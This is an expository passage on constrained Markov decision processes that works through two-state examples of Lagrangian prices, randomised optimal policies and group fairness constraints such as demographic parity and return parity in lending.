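In state 1 with d = ¼, staying incurs no cost and leaves an allowance of ½, which is enough to switch on the next step and stay in state 2 forever. The policy "stay once, switch, then stay" therefore meets the limit exactly. It has the same occupancy as the randomised stationary policy, so it also earns 1.25.

The state is now a pair, the original state and the remaining allowance, and Bellman's principle holds for such pairs. If transitions are random, the decision maker must also divide the allowance among the possible next states. The allowance can take a continuum of values, which makes methods based on a table of values effectively intractable, as Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024) note in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

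### Putting a price on the cost

The limit can enter the value program as a new variable. Give each limit a multiplier λₖ ≥ 0 and add the unused allowance, times its multiplier, to the objective. The result is the Lagrangian:

L(x, λ) = Σ r(s,a)x(s,a) + Σₖ λₖ [ dₖ − Σ cₖ(s,a)x(s,a) ]
= Σ [ r(s,a) − Σₖ λₖcₖ(s,a) ] x(s,a) + Σₖ λₖdₖ.

The second line is the first with its terms regrouped. For fixed λ, the last sum is a constant, and maximising the rest over occupancies is an ordinary MDP in which the reward is r minus price times cost. Any non-negative prices give an upper bound on the constrained optimum, because the added terms are not negative when x meets the limits. The dual program finds the lowest such bound:

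minimise (1 − γ) Σₛ μ(s)v(s) + Σₖ λₖdₖ
subject to v(s) ≥ r(s,a) − Σₖ λₖcₖ(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)v(s′) for every s and a,
λₖ ≥ 0 for every k.

In the example, a price λ lowers both rewards in state 2 by λ. Staying in state 1 forever still earns 1, and switching at once and then staying earns (3 − λ)/2. For λ between 0 and 3, one of these two policies is best, so the bound is the larger of 1 and (3 − λ)/2, plus λ/4:

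| Price λ | Stay in state 1 | Switch at once, then stay | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The lowest bound is 1.25, at a price of 1. The policy found above has the same reward, so it is optimal. At this price, the values are v = (2, 4). In state 1, staying gives 1 + ½ × 2 = 2 and switching gives ½ × 4 = 2, so the two actions tie.

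The limit's multiplier is also the rate at which the optimum changes as the limit rises. Raising the limit from 0.25 to 0.26 raises the optimum from 1.25 to 1.26. The limit stops binding at ½, and above that its multiplier is 0.

### The right price doesn't give the right policy

It would be convenient to find the price, subtract the priced cost from the reward and solve an ordinary MDP. At a price of 0.9, the best policy switches at once and spends twice the permitted time in state 2. At 1.1 it never switches and wastes the allowance. At exactly 1 the policy with switching probability p earns

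(1 + 2p)/(1 + p) − p/(1 + p) = 1,

whatever p is. The correct p = ⅓ is one of infinitely many solutions, and an algorithm that returns a deterministic policy will never find it. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, call the belief that a fixed price is enough the "scalarization fallacy".

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on how constrained MDPs differ from ordinary ones, compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy breaks even on average against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, but only the equal mixture still does so if the opponent can adapt. Similarly, in the example, p = ⅓ is the only choice for which changing the Lagrange multiplier cannot reduce the Lagrangian. If p is larger, the policy exceeds the cost limit, so raising the multiplier reduces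 the Lagrangian. If p is smaller, the policy stays below the limit, so lowering the multiplier reduces it.

The same post concludes that a constrained MDP is a counterexample to the view, held by many reinforcement learning researchers, that a single reward signal can express any goal. This holds if the states and actions have to stay the same, because an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy and a constrained one may not.

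Recovering a policy from the optimal prices is generally no easier than solving the original problem, according to Grontas and colleagues. The occupancy program avoids this step because its solution is x.

### Why the best stationary policy may have to randomise

The limit of ¼ cuts off two corners of the example's triangle of occupancies, because both deterministic stationary policies that switch out of state 1 spend more than ¼ of their time in state 2. The only deterministic stationary policy left is to stay in state 1 forever, which earns 1. The optimum is now at a new corner, halfway along the edge between that policy and the one that switches to state 2 at once and stays there. Deterministic stationary policies lie only at the triangle's original corners, so the optimal stationary policy randomises.

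*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example in which requiring a deterministic policy loses as much reward as possible. It has two states, left and right, and a second reward whose average must not be negative. In the left state, the decision maker can stay and receive nothing, or move right and receive 1 of the main reward and −1 of the second. The system never leaves the right state, where each step yields 1 of both rewards. Let γ = 0, so that only the first step counts, and suppose the system starts on the left with probability β > ½. The constraint on the second reward then requires staying on the left with probability at least (2β − 1)/β, and the optimal policy stays with exactly that probability.

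The optimal average reward is 2(1 − β), whereas the only feasible deterministic policy always stays and earns 1 − β. As β falls towards ½, the optimal reward approaches 1, the most any policy could earn even without the cost limit, while the deterministic policy's reward approaches ½, the least any policy could earn.

The example also shows that the best action in a state can depend on the start distribution. The optimal probability of staying on the left is ⅔ if β = ¾ and ⅓ if β = 0.6. Starting on the right more often gives a larger surplus of the second reward, which allows more moves from the left. Ding and colleagues work out the same example with γ = ¼ and find that staying with probability ½ is optimal when the start probability on the left is 7/9. No stationary policy in this example is optimal for every start distribution, whereas an ordinary MDP always has one that is.

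### How much randomisation is needed

A vertex of the constrained program has at most one extra randomised choice for each added limit. Adding a slack variable turns each of the K limits into an equation. If a vertex has positive mass at n states, the counting argument for the unconstrained program allows at most n positive variables, and the K limit rows raise this to n + K. Each visited state has at least one action with positive mass, which leaves at most K other positive variables. The slack of each limit that doesn't bind is one of these, so the number of extra actions is at most the number of limits that hold with equality.

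The example has two states and one limit, so an optimal solution needs at most three positive variables. The optimum has exactly three, with values ½, ¼ and ¼. A bank with 10,000 applicant states and two limits needs to randomise in at most two of those states.

*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* extends the bound to countably many states. If some policy meets all M limits, then some optimal stationary policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) applies Altman's version of the bound to trials that use earlier results to choose each patient's treatment.

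The same occupancy can also come from choosing a deterministic policy at random once, at the start. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a theorem of Feinberg and Rothblum for MDPs that eventually stop. With W limits, some optimal solution chooses at random among W + 1 deterministic policies, each differing from the next in one state. In the example, the decision maker would toss a fair coin and either stay in state 1 forever or switch at once.

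There are now three policies with the same average reward, 1.25, and the same average time in state 2. They treat individual runs differently:

| Policy | Random choices in a run | Chance that a run spends more than ¼ of its discounted time in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch with probability ⅓ at every step in state 1 | One at each step until the switch | ⅓ |
| Toss a coin once: stay forever or switch at once | One | ½ |
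| Stay once, switch, then stay | None | 0 |

The limit applies to the average total cost over runs, so all three policies satisfy it. If each run had to satisfy the limit, only the last policy would be acceptable. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) describes a similar difference. Mixing a profitable action that breaks the limit with a safe one can be strictly better than any single action when the limit applies to the average, but it doesn't help when the limit must hold at every step, because the violation still occurs whenever the profitable action is drawn.

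A stationary policy may have to randomise infinitely often. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* also constructs optimal policies that use memory, and the number of limits bounds how much these policies randomise in any run. If the limit in the example were 0.2, one random choice would be enough. The decision maker would stay once, then switch with probability 0.6 and otherwise stay once more before switching. The average time in state 2 would be 0.6 × ¼ + 0.4 × ⅛ = 0.2.

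### Insisting on a deterministic policy

There are good reasons to avoid randomising. A bank could give different decisions to two applicants with identical records, and only the random draw would explain the difference. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that a controlled random number generator can make such decisions reproducible but doesn't make them accountable. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives another example, a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

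But the problem becomes much harder if the policy must choose a single action in each state. Even deciding whether any deterministic stationary policy meets the limits is NP-hard. The proof in the blog post uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a network of points joined by one-way links has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. No known fast algorithm solves it for every network.

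Treat the N points as states and the links out of each point as its actions. Let γ = ½, start at a point s₀, and count 1 each time the system leaves s₀. A deterministic policy follows a fixed route. If it never returns to s₀, the discounted total is 1. If it first returns after m steps, it repeats the same loop forever, and the total is

1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1/(1 − γᵐ).

With three points and γ = 1/2, the possible totals are 1 (no return to s₀), 2 (m = 1), 4/3 (m = 2) and 8/7 (m = 3). One upper and one lower limit can together require the total to equal 1/(1 − γᴺ). A deterministic policy meets both limits only if m = N. Its loop visits no point twice before returning to s₀, so it must visit all N points. A fast way to decide whether any deterministic policy meets the limits would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly.

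Randomised policies avoid this difficulty because they can reach the required total by averaging. If one route gives a total of 1 and another gives 4/3, a mixture of the two can give 8/7 on average without a round trip through all three points. Linear programming finds such a mixture in polynomial time if one exists.

*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing near-optimal deterministic policies under several types of limit, including limits on expected cost, a case that had been open for nearly 25 years. McMahan, in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gives an algorithm for a broad class of limits whose policy earns at least the optimal reward but may exceed the limits by a small amount ε. Matching lower bounds show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more,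 unless every problem in the class NP can be solved in polynomial time.

### Strict feasibility

A constrained MDP is strictly feasible if some policy meets every limit with room to spare. This is Slater's condition. In symbols, there is an occupancy x̄ and a margin ξ > 0 such that

Σ cₖ(s,a) x̄(s,a) ≤ dₖ − ξ for every k.

With only one limit, we can check this by solving an ordinary MDP that minimises the cost. In the example the minimum is 0 and the limit is ¼, so the largest possible margin is ¼.

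Strict feasibility keeps the prices bounded. Let R* be the constrained optimum and R̄ the average reward of x̄. At the optimal prices no occupancy has a Lagrangian above R*, and the Lagrangian of x̄ is at least R̄ + ξ Σₖ λₖ. Therefore

Σₖ λₖ ≤ (R* − R̄) / ξ.

In the example, staying in state 1 earns 1 and meets the cost limit with a margin of ¼, so the Lagrange multiplier is at most (1.25 − 1)/¼ = 1, which is its exact value. Ding and colleagues use a bound of this type to restrict their algorithm's search for the multiplier to a finite interval. Many guarantees for learning a policy from data also assume a margin, since errors in the estimated model could otherwise make a feasible problem look infeasible.

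With finitely many states and actions, a feasible program and its dual have the same optimal value even without strict feasibility, and some choice of Lagrange multipliers attains it. Suppose the limit in the example is 0, so state 2 is forbidden. Staying in state 1 is feasible, but no policy is strictly feasible, since time in a state can't be negative. The optimum is 1, and the upper bound is the larger of 1 and (3 − λ)/2. This bound equals 1 for every λ ≥ 1, so the set of optimal multipliers has no upper limit.

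With infinitely many states or actions, showing that the primal and dual optimal values are equal does not show that either optimum is attained. *A Measure-Theoretic Formulation of Behavioral Systems* (Preciado, 2026) studies deterministic systems with continuous costs and compact sets of states and actions, over a fixed number of steps. In this setting, feasibility is enough for the two values to be equal, but the proof that some finite Lagrange multiplier attains the dual optimum uses strict feasibility.

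When an equation is written as two inequalities, no policy can satisfy both strictly, so the constraints are never strictly feasible. Suppose that the time in state 2 must be exactly ¼. The upper and lower limits each have a multiplier, and only the difference between them matters, which here must be 1. The pairs (1, 0) and (101, 100) are therefore both optimal, as is every other nonnegative pair with that difference. The same happens with a constraint that requires two groups to have exactly equal averages. Keeping the equation as one constraint, with a single multiplier of either sign, avoids this redundancy.

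## How are requirements of equal treatment written into the program?

A rule of equal treatment compares the occupancies of two groups, so the program must include both among its variables, whereas a cost limit concerns the occupancy of only one policy.

The two-state example now has two groups, α and β. Group α faces the original system. For group β, "switch" succeeds in state 1 with probability 2/3. When it fails, the system stays in state 1 and still gives no reward. Both groups start in state 1, each makes up half of the population, and the decision maker may use a different policy for each.

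Without a further requirement, these are two separate problems, and the best policy in both is to switch until the system reaches state 2 and then stay. As before, group α spends half of its discounted time in state 2 and earns an average reward of 1.5. For group β, the fraction x of discounted time spent in state 1 satisfies x = ½ + ½ × ⅓x, so x = 0.6. The remaining 0.4 is spent in state 2, for a reward of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The average over the population is 1.35.

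Suppose that being in state 2 benefits people, as good credit standing does, and that both groups must spend the same discounted share of time there.

### Two blocks of flow rows and one coupling row

The program's variables are group α's occupancy measure x_α, followed by group β's, x_β. Each group keeps its own flow equations, with its own start distribution and transition probabilities. The benefit g(s,a) is 1 in state 2 and 0 in state 1 in this example. Its discounted averages for the two groups are G_α and G_β, the sums of g(s,a)x_α(s,a) and g(s,a)x_β(s,a) over all states and actions. The equal treatment requirement is the single linear equation G_α − G_β = 0, which is called a coupling constraint because it involves the occupancy measures of both groups.

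With all the variables on the left, the example has these five rows, where an empty cell means zero:

| Row | α: 1,stay | α: 1,switch | α: 2,stay | α: 2,switch | β: 1,stay | β: 1,switch | β: 2,stay | β: 2,switch | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, α, state 1 | ½ | 1 | | −½ | | | | | ½ |
| Flow, α, state 2 | | −½ | ½ | 1 | | | | | 0 |
| Flow, β, state 1 | | | | | ½ | 5/6 | | −½ | ½ |
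| Flow, β, state 2 | | | | | | −⅓ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Equal time in state 2 | | | 1 | 1 | | | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Without the last row, the program would separate into two ordinary MDPs. Programs of any size have this structure, with a large block for each group and a few rows that link the blocks. With 10,000 states and two actions per group, the program has 40,000 variables, 20,000 flow rows and one coupling row.

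The objective weights each group's reward by its share of the population, here ½ each. For a group α policy that spends a share d of its time in state 2 and never leaves it, the reward is 1 + d, as in the constrained example. For group β, the flow row of state 2 gives x_β(1,switch) = 1.5d, which leaves 1 − 2.5d for staying in state 1 and a reward of 1 + 0.5d. Both rewards rise with d, so the best common d is the largest that both groups can reach, 0.4. Group β then always switches in state 1. Group α has x_α(1,stay) = 0.2 and x_α(1,switch) = x_α(2,stay) = 0.4, so it switches with probability 0.4/0.6 = ⅔. Group α's reward falls to 1.4, and the population average falls from 1.35 to 1.30.

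The solution has five positive variables and the program has five rows. Each of the two groups visits two states, so together they need at least four positive variables. The fifth comes from the coupling row and corresponds to the randomised choice in group α.

### Tolerances and the price of equality

Exact equality is often more than anyone asks for. The requirement |G_α − G_β| ≤ ε, with a tolerance ε, contains an absolute value, but it is equivalent to two linear inequalities:

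G_α − G_β ≤ ε
G_β − G_α ≤ ε.

In the example, a tolerance of ε lets group α's time in state 2 rise to 0.4 + ε, which raises the optimum to 1.30 + ε/2. The coupling row's multiplier w is therefore ½. At ε = 0.1, the optimum reaches 1.35 and the requirement stops binding.

Moving the coupling row into the objective with this multiplier gives two separate MDPs again. In this calculation, the reward for staying in state 2 falls from 3 to 2 for group α and rises from 3 to 4 for group β, although the actual rewards don't change. For group α, staying in state 1 forever then yields 1, the same as switching at once, which yields ½ × 2 = 1. Always switching remains best for group β and yields 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. The average of 1 and 1.6 is 1.30.

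Unlike exact equality, a positive tolerance ε also allows strict feasibility, because any pair of policies with equal averages meets both inequalities with a margin of ε.

### Which average has to be equal?

The row above expresses demographic parity, the requirement that both groups receive the benefit at the same average rate. The benefit can be a favourable decision instead of a state, and G is then the discounted approval rate. (Equality of opportunity compares only the qualified members of each group, which in general requires a ratio.)

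Replacing g with the reward r gives return parity, which *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* (Chi, Shen and colleagues, 2021) defines for two MDPs with the same states and actions. The two groups' expected discounted rewards may differ by at most ε, and the decision maker maximises the average of the two, weighted by population share. Here ε limits the difference between discounted totals, so with γ = ½ a tolerance of 0.2 is equivalent to 0.1 on the scale of averages.

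The choice matters a great deal in the example. Group β can't yield more than 1.2, so return parity forces group α down to 1.2 as well:

| Requirement | α: time in state 2 | β: time in state 2 | α: reward | β: reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.35 |
| Equal time in state 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.30 |
| Equal reward | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.20 |

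With equal rewards, group α gets half as much benefit as group β, although it had more before. Staying in state 1 earns the decision maker 1 per step, and group α spends most of its time doing that. So return parity is a sensible requirement when the reward measures what the group gets, such as users' satisfaction with a recommender system, but a poor one when it measures the lender's profit. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, raise this objection to methods that measure fairness by the decision maker's utility, using repeat loan applications as their example.

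Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by using two reward functions. The decision maker's reward is in the objective and the groups' reward is in the coupling rows. They call equality of the groups' expected total rewards "demographic parity", a term that some other papers use for equal approval rates.

Chi and colleagues also ask whether the policies that are best for each group separately already satisfy return parity. They test this by adding the parity inequalities to the value program. When the answer is no, this program can't find the best pair of policies that satisfies parity, for the same reason that the value program can't handle a cost limit. In the example, v_α(1) = 3 and v_β(1) = 2.4 without the constraint. Requiring exact equality would raise v_β(1) to 3, which no policy achieves, and the program's optimum would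 be 1.5, more than the 1.35 that the best unconstrained pair earns. Finding the best pair under parity requires putting the parity constraint in the occupancy program instead.

A benefit can also depend on the next state. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) defines a gain in qualification for each transition between states and requires the expected total gain to be the same in both groups. This requirement is still a linear row, because averaging the gain over next states, Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) g(s,s′), gives a function of state and action. The gain between two states must equal the sum of the gains along any path between them, so over a fixed number of steps the total depends only on where a person starts and ends. Two groups can therefore meet the requirement even if one improves steadily and the other improves only at the last step.

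### The program of Wen, Bastani and Topcu

Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2021), in *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, the published version of *Fairness with Dynamics*, treat both groups as parts of one MDP. A state is a pair (z,s), where z is the group label and s is everything else, such as a credit record. One occupancy x covers both groups and sums to 1 over all of them. Let p_z be the share of people in group z. Their Algorithm 1 solves a program that, in the notation used here, reads

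maximise Σ r((z,s),a) x((z,s),a)
subject to the flow equations,
(1/p_z) Σₛ,ₐ g((z,s),a) x((z,s),a) = c for each group z,
x ≥ 0.

The constant c is an extra variable that can be positive or negative and does not appear in the objective. It represents the common level of benefit, and solving the program sets it to whichever level allows the highest reward.

Dividing by p_z turns a group's total into an average per member. If group α were 80% of the population and group β 20%, requiring the undivided totals to be equal would give members of group β, on average, four times the benefit of members of group α.

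The division is linear only because p_z is a constant, and this is where the separability assumption comes in: a person's label never changes. The average benefit in group z is really a ratio, the benefit collected in states with label z divided by the time X_z spent in those states. Add up the flow equations over all states with label z. Nobody enters or leaves the group, so

X_z = (1 − γ)p_z + γX_z,

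and therefore X_z = p_z whatever the policy does.

Suppose instead that the groups were renters and homeowners. A loan can turn a renter into a homeowner, so X_z would depend on the policy. Setting two such ratios equal and multiplying out gives products of variables, which a linear program cannot contain. One fix is to define the groups by their initial label and store that label in the state, where it never changes.

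Satija and colleagues write that this formulation requires the groups to have the same transition probabilities. The argument for linearity doesn't need that. It uses only the fixed label, and P can depend on z like on any other part of the state. Their own program gives every group its own flow block, start distribution and transition probabilities over a fixed number of steps. They prove that multiplying each group's occupancy by its share,

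x((z,s),a) = p_z x_z(s,a),

gives a valid occupancy of the combined MDP. The single program and the block program are therefore the same program in different units. In the example, the combined occupancy has 0.2 on state 2 in each group, and dividing by ½ gives c = 0.4.

The program in Algorithm 1 provably finds an optimal fair policy if and only if a fair policy exists. Both directions follow from the correspondence between policies and occupancies.

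If a fair policy exists, even one that depends on history, its occupancy and the common benefit level c satisfy every constraint, so the program is feasible and has an optimal solution. The stationary policy with the optimal occupancy is fair, and no fair policy earns more reward, because the occupancy of every fair policy is feasible.

Conversely, any solution of the program is the occupancy of a fair policy. If no fair policy exists, the program is infeasible, and an exact solver reports this instead of returning a nearly fair policy.

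The resulting policy generally depends on the group label. In state 1, group α switches with probability ⅔ and group β always switches. Requiring both groups to follow the same policy is a further constraint, and it isn't linear in the occupancies.

### More than two groups

Satija and colleagues write one tolerance requirement for every pair of groups. With K groups this makes K(K − 1) inequalities, or 90 for ten groups. The variable c allows a shorter list:

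c ≤ G_z ≤ c + ε for each group z.

All the pairwise gaps are at most ε exactly when every G_z lies between c and c + ε for some number c. If the gaps are at most ε, c can be the smallest G_z, and any two numbers between c and c + ε differ by at most ε. Ten groups then need 20 inequalities. Exact equality among K groups takes K − 1 equations, so by the counting argument for cost limits, an optimal policy needs at most K − 1 extra randomised choices in all.

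Groups can also overlap. A lender that treats men and women equally on average, and likewise people with low and high incomes, may still treat women with low incomes worse than everyone else. Dividing people in two in d different ways produces 2ᵈ intersections, which is more than a million for d = 20. The constraints are still linear, but there are too many to list practically, so the algorithms in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) use an optimisation routine to search for the group with the worst violation.

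### Equality at every step

Equal discounted averages allow an early advantage to cancel a later disadvantage. Suppose the decision maker tosses a biased coin once for each member of group α. With probability 0.8 the member switches at once, and otherwise stays in state 1 forever. The average time in state 2 is 0.8 × ½ = 0.4, which satisfies the coupling row. The chance of being in state 2 at each step is nevertheless different from group β's:

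| Step | β, always switching | α, switching with probability ⅔ at each step | α, one toss at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.8 |
| Discounted average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Under the single toss, a fifth of group α never reaches state 2, while almost everyone in group β eventually does. The equality also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the same two policies would give group β an average of 0.86 and group α 0.72.

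Tossing one coin for the whole of group α would cause another problem, because the group's average would be ½ or 0, never 0.4. Eaton and colleagues face this problem because their algorithms return a random mixture of policies that satisfies the constraints in expectation. They address it by penalising only the positive part of each violation, so that slack under one policy can't make up for a violation under another.

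Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, require equality at each step of a process with a fixed number of steps. Under their version of demographic parity, the probability of a favourable decision at step t is the same in both groups, for every t. A single discounted occupancy can't express this because it has already added the steps together. In the finite-horizon program, with its occupancies xₜ(s,a), the requirement becomes one coupling row per step:

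Σₛ xₜ,α(s,approve) − Σₛ xₜ,β(s,approve) = 0 for every t.

A process with eight steps has eight such rows, and each may force one more randomised choice.

Stepwise equality implies equality of the discounted averages for every discount factor. Conversely, if two fixed policies give equal averages for every discount factor, the gap at each step must be zero. In practice, the stepwise constraints prevent a policy from making up for unequal treatment now with better treatment later. Someone who needs a loan this year gains nothing from their group's higher approval rate in ten years. The constraints also let an auditor check one year's decisions without forecasting the rest.

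Earlier work combined stepwise fairness with a decision maker who maximises only the current step's reward. Deng and colleagues keep the stepwise fairness constraints but maximise the total reward, so a lender can make a loan now because it will improve the applicant's later prospects. The lender sees an applicant's credit score but not whether the applicant would repay, so its decisions must not depend on this hidden part of the state. That condition makes the full program quadratic, while the parity constraints are linear.

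For a process that never ends, one proposal is to require γᵗ times the gap at step t to stay within a tolerance. If the tolerance is the same at every step, this requirement eventually has no effect. With γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.05, even a gap of 1 is allowed from step 29 onwards.

Stepwise constraints can also be too strict. If one group starts in state 2 and the other in state 1, the gap in time spent in state 2 is 1 at step 0 under every policy, although equal discounted averages may still be possible. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests a compromise by measuring demographic parity as the absolute gap in approval rates, averaged over the steps. Applied to time in state 2 over steps 0 to 3, this measure is zero for the policy that switches with probability ⅔ and 0.096 for the single toss. A linear program can limit this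 measure by adding one variable per step, requiring it to be at least as large as the gap and its negative, and limiting the average of these variables.

### Levelling down

In the example, requiring equality reduces group α's time in state 2 by a fifth and leaves group β's unchanged at 0.4, while the decision maker loses 0.05. Philosophers use cases like this to make the levelling-down objection to equality, which is that a rule seems to aim at the wrong thing if it can be satisfied by making some people worse off and nobody better off.

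Satija and colleagues acknowledge that their method can make two groups' outcomes similar by making one group do worse. In their small grid world, one group moves reliably and the other is thrown off course at random. The fair policy sends the reliable group on a slightly longer route so that both groups take a similar time to reach the goal. They warn against using the method where that notion of fairness is unsuitable.

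*Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) contrasts equal chances of a benefit with an alternative ideal, the least possible harm to the least advantaged. The alternative is also a linear program:

maximise t
subject to the flow equations of each group,
G_z ≥ t for each group z,
x ≥ 0.

The minimax program maximizes the smallest of the groups' benefits. It is always feasible, because any policies satisfy its rows if t is low enough, whereas a program with parity rows may be infeasible.

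In the example the optimum is t = 0.4, which group β attains by always switching. Group α's time in state 2 can then be anything from 0.4 to 0.5, so the parity solution is one of the optimal solutions. A second program chooses among these solutions by maximising the reward subject to G_z ≥ 0.4 for both groups. Group α gets 0.5 again and the average reward returns to 1.35.

Eaton and colleagues use this second form, which maximizes total reward subject to a minimum for every group. They note that a minimum of 0 is always feasible because their rewards are non-negative. They also argue that minimax solutions dominate equal ones, with every group receiving more. A slightly weaker claim, that every group receives at least as much, is easy to prove. If some policies give every group the same benefit c, then t = c is feasible, so the minimax optimum is at least c and every group gets at least c.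 Some groups may not get more than c, as with group β here.

One reply in favor of parity is that the groups often compete for a limited resource. Suppose that state 2 ties up capital, and there is only enough for the whole population to spend an average of 0.4 of its time there. Time in state 2 brings in twice as much extra reward from group α as from group β, so maximizing reward alone gives group α its maximum of 0.5 and leaves 0.3 for group β, with an average reward of 1.325. Parity gives both groups 0.4 and an average reward of 1.30. The time that group α loses now goes to group β, and the minimax program also chooses 0.4 for each group. In this example, levelling down occurs only when capital is left over.

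Another reply is that the model may leave out harm caused by the gap itself. Satija and colleagues describe a college that consistently admits more people from one group, which encourages that group to apply and discourages the other. If the state doesn't include applications, the program treats the better-off group's advantage as harmless to everyone else. They also mention that regulation may forbid a lender from rejecting one group more often than another, whatever the effect on the worst-off.

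Parity also gives the decision maker more to gain from helping the worse-off group. If better support for group β raised its highest attainable time in state 2 from 0.40 to 0.41, the average reward would rise by 0.02 under parity, because group α's time could rise too, but by only 0.015 under the minimax rule. This advantage matters only if the decision maker can change the transition probabilities, for instance by offering financial advice. Satija and colleagues suggest this kind of redesign of the environment as future work, and expect it to be much harder than choosing a policy.

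A compromise is to put the gap between the groups into the objective. Blandin and Kash combine three aims, the decision maker's utility, the groups' qualification and a small difference between the groups, and show that suitable weights guarantee that a "no-harm" principle is respected. In the example, a simple linear version of this idea adds κ(G_α + G_β) − ηu to the average reward, where κ and η are non-negative weights and the extra variable u is at least as large as both G_α − G_β and G_β − G_α. Lowering group α's time in state 2 by 0.01 reduces the average reward by 0.005 and the weighted benefit by 0.01κ, but it also narrows the gap, which reduces the penalty by 0.01η. The program therefore levels group α down only if η is greater than κ + ½.

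## Which constraints on policies are not linear?

Parity rows and cost limits restrict outcomes, such as how much time a group spends in state 2. Each outcome is the average of a known function of state and action, so it is linear in the occupancies. Other rules restrict the policy itself. A lender may have to approve some minimum share of applicants in every state, or give applicants with the same record the same chance of a loan whatever their group. These rules concern action probabilities, and in the occupancy program an action probability is a ratio of variables:

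π(a|s) = x(s,a) / x(s), where x(s) = Σₐ′ x(s,a′).

### A test for linearity

A ratio causes no trouble if the rule compares it with a known number. Suppose the approval probability must be at least η in every state. Multiplying by x(s) gives

x(s,approve) ≥ η x(s),

which is linear because η is a constant. If the policy never visits s, the row reads 0 ≥ 0, and the decision maker can simply choose a probability there that respects the floor. Deng and colleagues use such a floor so that every kind of applicant still gets some approvals while their algorithm learns from data. In episode k the floor is k^(−1/3), so it fades as the data accumulate.

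The same step works for any linear rule about the actions in a single state, but not for a rule that ties two states together. Suppose approval must be at least as likely in good standing as in poor standing. Multiplying by both denominators gives

x(good,approve) x(poor) ≥ x(poor,approve) x(good),

and each side is now a product of unknowns. Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, prove the general version. A linear inequality on the action probabilities of k states becomes a polynomial inequality of degree k in the occupancies, and the two are equivalent if every policy visits every state.

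A formula with products might still have a linear equivalent, just as a tolerance written with an absolute value does. A convexity test can rule this out, because the points that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities form a convex set, even if the list uses extra variables. So if two occupancies satisfy a rule but the point halfway between them doesn't, no set of linear constraints can express the rule.

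A constraint can be convex without being linear. A disc, for example, is convex, but no finite list of linear inequalities describes it. Milosevic and Scherf give an example in which a new policy must imitate an old one, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) of at most 0.1 bits. Convex constraints like this one, together with a concave objective, make a convex program, which is harder to solve than a linear one but still manageable. For non-convex problems they use local methods, which can stop at a policy that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

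### One policy for both groups

A lender that may not use an applicant's group has to follow a shared policy, so that the action probabilities are equal state by state:

x_α(s,a) / x_α(s) = x_β(s,a) / x_β(s) for every s and a.

Neither side is a known number. Cross-multiplying gives products of one group's variables with the other's, and with two actions the rule comes down to one equation per state:

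x_α(s,stay) x_β(s,switch) = x_α(s,switch) x_β(s,stay).

The two-group example shows that this rule fails the convexity test. Take two shared policies, "never switch" and "always switch", where the second means switching in state 1 until it works and then staying in state 2. Then average their occupancies:

| | α: 1,stay | α: 1,switch | α: 2,stay | β: 1,stay | β: 1,switch | β: 2,stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
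| Never switch | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always switch | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Midpoint | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

At the midpoint, group α switches in state 1 with probability 0.25/0.75 = 1/3 and group β with probability 0.3/0.8 = 3/8. The policies differ, so the midpoint breaks the rule. The probabilities differ because attempts to switch sometimes fail in group β. Its members therefore spend longer in state 1 when they always switch, which gives switching more weight in the average.

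A shared policy costs nothing by itself here, since always switching is best for both groups. Combined with equal time in state 2, it costs a great deal. Let p be the shared probability of switching in state 1 and q the shared probability of switching in state 2. The flow equations give the time in state 2 as

G_α = p / (1 + q + p) and G_β = (2p/3) / (1 + q + 2p/3).

Both have the form t/(1 + q + t), which strictly increases with t, so they are equal only if p = 2p/3, which means p = 0. The only shared policy that treats the groups equally is never to switch, and then nobody reaches state 2.

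| Requirement | Best average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 1.35 |
| Shared policy | 1.35 |
| Equal time in state 2 | 1.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

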